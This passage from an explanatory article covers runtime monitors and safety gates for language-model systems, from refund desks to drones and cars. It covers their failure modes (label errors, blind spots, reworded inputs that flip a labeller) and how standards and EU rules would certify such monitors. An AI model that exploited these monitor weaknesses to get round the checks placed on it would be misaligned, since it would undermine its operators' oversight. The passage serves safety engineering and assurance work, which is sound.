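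The labeller can also abstain by returning "unknown" when its score for `approval` is neither clearly high nor clearly low. The monitor then keeps both possible states, as it did for the missing record above, and the gate holds the refund and refers it to the supervisor. Abstention doesn't help when the score is clearly high or low but wrong.

### A fast detector with a slower model behind it

Running a large model on every observation may take too long, particularly on a robot. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early solution. A fast detector looks for unusual observations by comparing embeddings, which a small model can produce with little computation. Only when the detector flags an observation does a larger generative model reason about whether the anomaly calls for a safety intervention. If it does, a planner carries out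 the fallback. The researchers tested the detector in three text-based environments and on self-driving scenes, and the full system on a simulated drone and a real quadrotor with an onboard computer.

The robot keeps moving while the larger model works. A drone flying at 5 metres per second covers 10 metres while it waits two seconds for an answer, so its planner must ensure that a safe fallback will still be available at the end of that distance. The Simplex architecture has the same requirement.

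Using two stages also means that either one can miss a danger. If the detector flags 95% of dangers and the larger model recognises 90% of the ones it receives, together they catch 85.5%. False alarms fall too, since both stages have to be wrong to raise one. A further difficulty is that anomaly detectors look for what is unusual, which is not the same as what is unsafe. A person stepping into the road may look quite ordinary to a detector trained on city driving.

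Some 2026 systems described earlier divide fast and slow work differently. In Steins;Gate Drive, the language model plans ahead. Embedding temporal logic lets a monitor check the order of visual events as well as whether a single image looks unusual.

### Testing whether an answer survives rewording

In *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation*, Levy and colleagues (2026) use statistics to assess the language model itself. Their method, RoMA, estimates how robust a model's output is to changes in its input. They tested it with changes of meaning, category and spelling. This "robustness" is unrelated to the safety margin of the same name in signal temporal logic.

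Such an estimate could show that one misspelt word is enough to change a labeller's output from "not approved" to "approved". But a stable label can still be wrong, since the labeller may mislabel every version of a sentence in the same way. A statistical estimate also can't rule out that an attacker will find a wording that changes the label. The paper reports cutting the time needed from hours to minutes, which is still far too slow for a gate that checks each payment. The method seems better suited to testing a labeller before deployment and after each update.

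### The guarantee that remains

Li and colleagues prove that each of SpecGuard's automata accepts a labelled trace exactly when the trace satisfies the automaton's formula. They state that their proofs cover only the labelled trace and don't assume that the labels are right. Any such proof still holds with a learned labeller, but the company can then draw only probabilistic conclusions about the actual conversation. The chance of a wrong verdict is at most the chance that the labeller got at least one relevant label wrong during the run.

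Each SpecGuard alarm comes with the rule, the turns and the words that produced it, so an auditor can trace a false alarm to the label that caused it. In a test on 5,000 random traces, the software reproduced all 1,652 of these explanations from the stored evidence. The test confirms how the monitor reached its verdicts, but it used artificial traces, so it doesn't check whether the matchers label real messages correctly.

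For some rules, only errors in one direction can make the gate unsafe. In G (refund → O approval), an extra `refund` label or a missing `approval` label can only make the gate stricter, so the gate stays safe as long as the labeller never misses a refund or adds a false approval. The refund desk can meet both conditions without a learned labeller, because refunds appear as payment calls and approvals come from the supervisor's system.

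Redesigning the software can sometimes remove the need to interpret conversations, too. LeanGuard's trusted confirmation screen records a customer's consent as an event, so nobody has to infer it from the conversation. A rule against abusive messages still requires interpreting the text. A learned label can hold back a message that the other checks would have let through, but the company has to measure how much abuse the labeller misses.

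## Can a monitored system be certified?

A company can decide for itself how many wrong refunds to tolerate, but the maker of an aircraft or a self-driving car often has to convince a regulator or an independent assessor that the product is safe enough for its intended use. Existing software standards provide no settled way to do that for a language model. A monitor may avoid this problem because the assessor can examine the monitor instead of the model, provided that the monitor and its fallback keep the system safe.

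### What a certifier asks for

Suppose a language model steers a delivery drone. A certifier would want the maker to supply:

1. *Identified hazards.* The maker lists the ways the drone could hurt someone, such as flying out of its permitted area into a crowd, and how severe each would be.
2. *Traceable requirements.* Each hazard leads to a requirement ("stay inside the geofence"), and each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.
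3. *Evidence in proportion to risk.* A fault that could kill people calls for more evidence than one that delays a parcel.
4. *Control of changes.* The maker knows which version is flying and what to check again after an update.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes this approach to AI. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) calls proportionality a cornerstone and ties the amount of evidence needed to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the system.

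DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software since 2011, grades software from level E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to level A, where it could be catastrophic. The higher levels require more evidence, including links between requirements, code and tests. Nobody can link a requirement such as an altitude limit to the parameters that enforce it in a language model, as an engineer can with the code of a conventional autopilot. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis from 2021, lists reasons the industry can't reliably use its existing standards for AI.

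### ASTM F3269 moves the requirement to the monitor

*Runtime assurance* starts from the idea behind the Simplex architecture. If a monitor catches every dangerous command in time and a trusted fallback keeps the drone safe, the drone's safety doesn't depend on the model, so certification may require less evidence about the model. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) argues that a learned component may still behave in surprising ways, but the architecture prevents this from affecting safety. This claim holds only where the monitor and the fallback both work.

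ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) turns the idea into requirements for unmanned aircraft. Its parts would apply to the drone as follows.

| ASTM's term | On the drone |
|---|---|
| Complex function (the part without the usual evidence) | The language model that chooses the route |
| Input manager | Software that checks whether each position reading is plausible given the last one and the drone's speed |
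| Safety monitor | A check on how close the drone is to the geofence |
| Recovery function | A simple program that turns the drone back or lands it |
| Switch | Software that passes on commands from either the model or the recovery function |

The complex function can also be a person. In ASTM's example of a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground, the complex function is the pilot, who is licensed but may become disoriented or lose consciousness.

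The designer must define two limits. The *predefined bounds* mark where safe operation ends, and any breach of them counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. The *trigger threshold* lies inside them and leaves enough room for the recovery function to act. The designer must also account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. These requirements are mandatory ("shall"), while an acceptable false-alarm rate and protection against rapid switching are only recommended ("should").

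ASTM also requires the designer to work out where the arrangement protects the aircraft. Let D_M be the set of operating conditions in which at least one monitor works, and D_R the set in which at least one recovery function works. The coverage is

D_RTA = D_M ∩ D_R

or the conditions that belong to both sets. Suppose the drone's monitor needs a satellite signal, which is available over fields and over a lake but not under a bridge. The recovery function can land the drone on the fields or under the bridge, but not on the lake. Only the fields are in both sets, so the designer must ensure that the drone flies nowhere else.

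Everything in the table except the model needs the usual evidence. ASTM requires the designer to develop the monitor, the switch, the input manager and the recovery function to whatever level the safety assessment demands. This is feasible for a geofence check but much harder if the monitor depends on a learned labeller, because the monitor may use only data that the input manager has validated. The input manager can check a position against the drone's speed, but it may have no independent measurement for checking a label such as "the customer has consented".

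RoboGuard would probably not qualify as a safety monitor under this standard, because the trusted language model that writes its new formulas for each scene is no easier to assure than the planner it restrains.

ASTM describes runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance and expects the practice to help manufacturers win approval for functions that are hard to certify. But an aviation authority still has to accept that alternative for a particular aircraft. ASTM also recommends that designers not use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

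### How ISO 26262 divides a requirement

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, uses a related method. It assigns each safety requirement a level from A to D, with D the strictest, or "QM" if ordinary quality management is enough. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it.

A maker may divide a level D requirement between two elements as C and A, B and B, or D and QM. For a car that a language model directs, the obvious choice is to assign D to the monitor and its fallback, and QM to the model. This hardly reduces the total burden, because the monitor and fallback must still meet level D.

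The division is valid only if each element could meet the original requirement by itself and the two are sufficiently independent. A shared camera could undermine that independence, because a single camera failure could both cause the model to steer towards a person and prevent the monitor from detecting the danger.

ISO 26262 also deals mainly with malfunctions. A camera system that works as designed but doesn't recognise a person in a wheelchair falls under a companion standard, ISO 21448. A certifier would need evidence about both kinds of failure, because either could prevent the monitor from braking.

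### What independence is worth

Let λ be the number of unsafe proposals the model makes per hour and m the share that the monitor misses. If the monitor is as likely to miss one unsafe proposal as another, unsafe proposals get through at a rate of λm per hour. With λ = 0.001 and m = 1%, that is 0.00001 per hour, or one every 100,000 hours.

Now suppose that the monitor is blind to a share β of the unsafe cases, perhaps because it uses the same camera as the model or because nobody wrote the necessary rule. The rate becomes

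r = λ(β + (1 − β)m)

| Monitor and fallback | Share of unsafe proposals that cause a violation | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor misses 1%, no blind spot | 1% | 0.00001 |
| Blind to a tenth, misses 1% of the rest | 10.9% | about 0.00011 |
| Blind to a tenth, catches all the rest | 10% | 0.0001 |
| Blind to a tenth, misses 1% of the rest, and the fallback fails 1% of the time | 11.8% | about 0.00012 |

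The blind spot makes violations about 11 times as frequent, and perfecting the monitor on the cases it can detect barely helps. Giving the monitor its own sensor or looking for missing rules would help more.

For large passenger aircraft, regulators expect a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ an hour). If every unsafe proposal that got through caused a catastrophe, the system would exceed that limit by a factor of 10,000 with the monitor that has no blind spot, and by about 110,000 with the one blind to a tenth. American guidance accepts one in a million for the simplest light aeroplanes, which is still ten times lower than the rate with the better monitor. Runtime assurance can still contribute to a certifiable design, but a 99% detection rate is far too low unless unsafe proposals are extremely rare or other safeguards usually prevent the harm.

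### How many tests a claim needs

A claim that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of unsafe cases also needs evidence. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of n independent test cases without a miss would be 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this has to be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The maker therefore needs 299 cases without a miss. If the monitor misses one, the number rises to 473.

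To meet the 10⁻⁹ target with the same model, the monitor could miss only one unsafe proposal in a million, and showing that would take about 3 million cases. Demonstrating the target by flying the whole system would take about 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, or roughly 340,000 years for one aircraft, so certifiers also need an argument about the design. A proof that a monitor matches its formula covers every trace, so the maker needs these tests mainly for the parts that no proof covers, such as the sensors and labels.

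The figure of 299 also holds only if the cases are independent and represent real use. RoboGuard's 70 harmful requests were ten wordings of each of seven behaviours, so they provide less evidence than 70 unrelated cases. If a monitor can't detect a tenth of the unsafe cases, a representative set of 299 should contain about 30 that it misses, and the maker would notice. Such a flaw is likely to go unnoticed only if the test set omits the same cases, for example because the engineers took the rules and the tests from the same incomplete list of hazards.

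### New rules for AI in aircraft and cars

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, is working on a standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983/ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, while EUROCAE's page for the working group gave a target of 31 December 2026. Besides being published, the standard has to be accepted by aviation authorities before it can be a route to approval.

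EASA's own rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a general proposal on trustworthy AI that covers systems that assist people or work with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not responded to them. A planned second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

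In June 2026, EASA also released a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which a human may not be present. Its September paper lists language models among the emerging technologies to be discussed at a conference that month. Europe therefore doesn't yet have a finished rule written specifically for aircraft steered by a language model.

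ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and helps manufacturers build a safety argument for AI components. As a publicly available specification (PAS), it is more provisional than a full ISO standard. UL 4600 covers autonomous products, including self-driving cars. It calls for a *safety case*, a structured argument that links safety claims to evidence, but doesn't prescribe a particular design. It also calls for measurements during use that show whether the claims still hold. A monitor could supply some of these measurements, such as how often the fallback took over.

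### Logging, oversight and robustness in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems. Three of its articles are directly relevant to monitoring.

| Article | What the provider must build in | What a monitor can contribute | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | Automatic recording of events over the system's lifetime | A trace of attempts, verdicts and effects | Actions that bypass every control boundary |
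| 14, human oversight | Means for people to understand, override and stop the system, and to avoid relying on it too much | Holding an action until a person decides | Whether that person has the time and information to judge |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Levels appropriate to the system's purpose; backup or fail-safe plans are one way to provide robustness | A gate and a fallback | Wrong labels and missing rules |

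The articles don't require temporal logic or a formal monitor, so a provider could use ordinary code. A provider with a formal monitor would still have to show that it meets each duty.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements weren't ready. According to a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under certain EU safety laws.

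Those products include medical devices and toys, but not cars, civil aircraft or trains. As Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains, the EU brings in AI requirements for cars, aircraft and trains through each sector's own laws. The makers of the drone and the self-driving car therefore can't simply follow Articles 12, 14 and 15. They have to wait for aviation and vehicle rules based on those articles, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first step towards the aviation rules.

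The refund desk is probably not high-risk, because ordinary customer service isn't among the listed fields. A similar agent that decided who receives public benefits would probably be high-risk.

A new definition of "safety component" could affect monitors in products the Act covers. According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people. A monitor that runs hand-written rules may not be an AI system, but a learned labeller that detects people for that monitor is one, and the labeller's failure could injure someone. Adding such a labeller to make a product safer could therefore introduce another high-risk component.

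### Can a model's draft count as evidence?

Suppose a language model drafts the formula for the drone's geofence rule. Whether that draft can support an approval depends on how it is checked before anyone relies on it. In a non-binding discussion paper, EASA suggests that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output for safety without such a check, EASA says the maker should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

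Aviation already treats conventional tools much the same way. DO-330, the tool-qualification supplement to DO-178C, has five levels, with level 1 the strictest. A tool that could put an error into flight software needs stricter qualification than one that could only fail to detect an error. A model that writes the specification for an airborne monitor could introduce an error, so for level A software it would need level 1 qualification. That requires evidence similar to what the flight software itself needs, so the maker would face the original problem of certifying a language model.

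Verifying each formula seems much more practical. The evidence then comes from the verification rather than the draft, and an engineer can have a model write the draft just as they might ask a junior colleague. But the automatic checks described earlier are not enough, as NeuroNL2LTL's results showed. Independent verification needs someone who knows what the requirement means. If the same model writes the formula and its tests, both may contain the same mistake.

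The compiler that turns the formula into a monitor is also a tool, so the maker has to qualify it or verify its output. A system that translates instructions into formulas during flight is harder to certify, because nobody can review the formulas before use. Such a system is part of the drone's operating software and would need the same kind of evidence as the rest of that software.

Ferrando proposes three kinds of certification evidence from combining language models with monitors: links from written requirements to monitors, forecasts of violations, and explanations of rejected outputs. The explanations seem closest to usable, because a monitor can already record which rule an action broke. Links generated by a model only record where a formula came from, so a reviewer still has to confirm that the formula is right. Forecasts would need evidence of calibration, which the ProbGuard tests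 didn't provide. Ferrando acknowledges that certification frameworks would have to change to accept evidence gathered while a system runs. His proposals are not requirements of ISO 26262, DO-178C or the AI Act.

### Who answers for a missing rule?

Suppose the drone stays inside its geofence but flies into a crane that no rule mentions. The monitor worked correctly, and the model proposed a route that every formula allowed. Under ASTM's standard, the designer, meaning the person or organisation that develops or integrates the monitored system, is responsible for this gap in the rules. The designer has to define bounds that keep the aircraft safe, whether a person or a model drafted the formulas.

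The AI Act places most duties on the provider of the high-risk system. A company that adapts a general AI system for a high-risk use becomes the provider. The original provider must then cooperate, for example by disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. The amended Act also requires the provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt from this requirement unless they supply general-purpose AI models.

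These duties determine who must prevent and document the fault. Who pays compensation is a separate question. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person generally has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that a particular engineer was careless. Evidence that the maker left out a safety rule could help prove a defect, although a court would have to decide in each case.

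Ferrando argues that responsibility must stay transparent when a model's suggestions pass through a monitor, but he doesn't say who should bear it. Traceability can help by showing where an error was made. If the crane appears in the list of hazards but not in the requirements, the maker left it out when writing the requirements. If a requirement mentions cranes but no formula does, the fault lies in the translation or its review. If cranes aren't on any list, the hazard analysis was incomplete, and no check on the formulas would have found the gap.

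### What a model update does to an approval

A language model's vendor may release a new version every few months, much more often than aircraft makers usually recertify their products. According to ASTM, an advantage of its 2021 edition is that designers can upgrade the complex function after certification with minimal changes to the approval.

Whether a monitored drone's safety argument still holds after a model update depends on what the argument assumes about the model. If the monitor and fallback keep the drone within its bounds whatever the model proposes, a new model doesn't affect the argument. If the argument relies on the model making only 0.001 unsafe proposals an hour, the update removes one of its premises. If the new model makes twice as many and the monitor misses the same share of them, the rate of violations doubles. The new model might also fail in new ways, increasing the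 share that the monitor misses.

| Evidence | After the model changes |
|---|---|
| Proof that the monitor matches its formula | Still valid |
| Tests of the fallback | Still valid in the conditions tested |
| Rate of unsafe proposals | Measure again |
| Miss rate on unsafe proposals from the old model | Test again with the new model's proposals |
| False alarms and unfinished tasks | Measure again |
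| Accuracy of labels from the updated model | Measure again |

As ContrAgent's results with two Gemini models suggest, an update can leave the safety result unchanged and still make the product much less useful.

Under the AI Act, a *substantial modification* requires a new conformity assessment. A change counts as substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. A provider might be able to plan for updates by specifying which tests each new model must pass behind the same monitor, though it isn't yet clear what assessors will accept. An update could also bring an older system under the Act. According to Mondaq, systems already in service when the high-risk duties begin are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly.

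Either way, the maker has to know when the model changes. If the drone uses a model hosted by a vendor that can replace it without notice, the maker can't tell which version its evidence applies to. A contract that fixes the version and requires the vendor to give notice before withdrawing it would give the maker time to repeat the tests.
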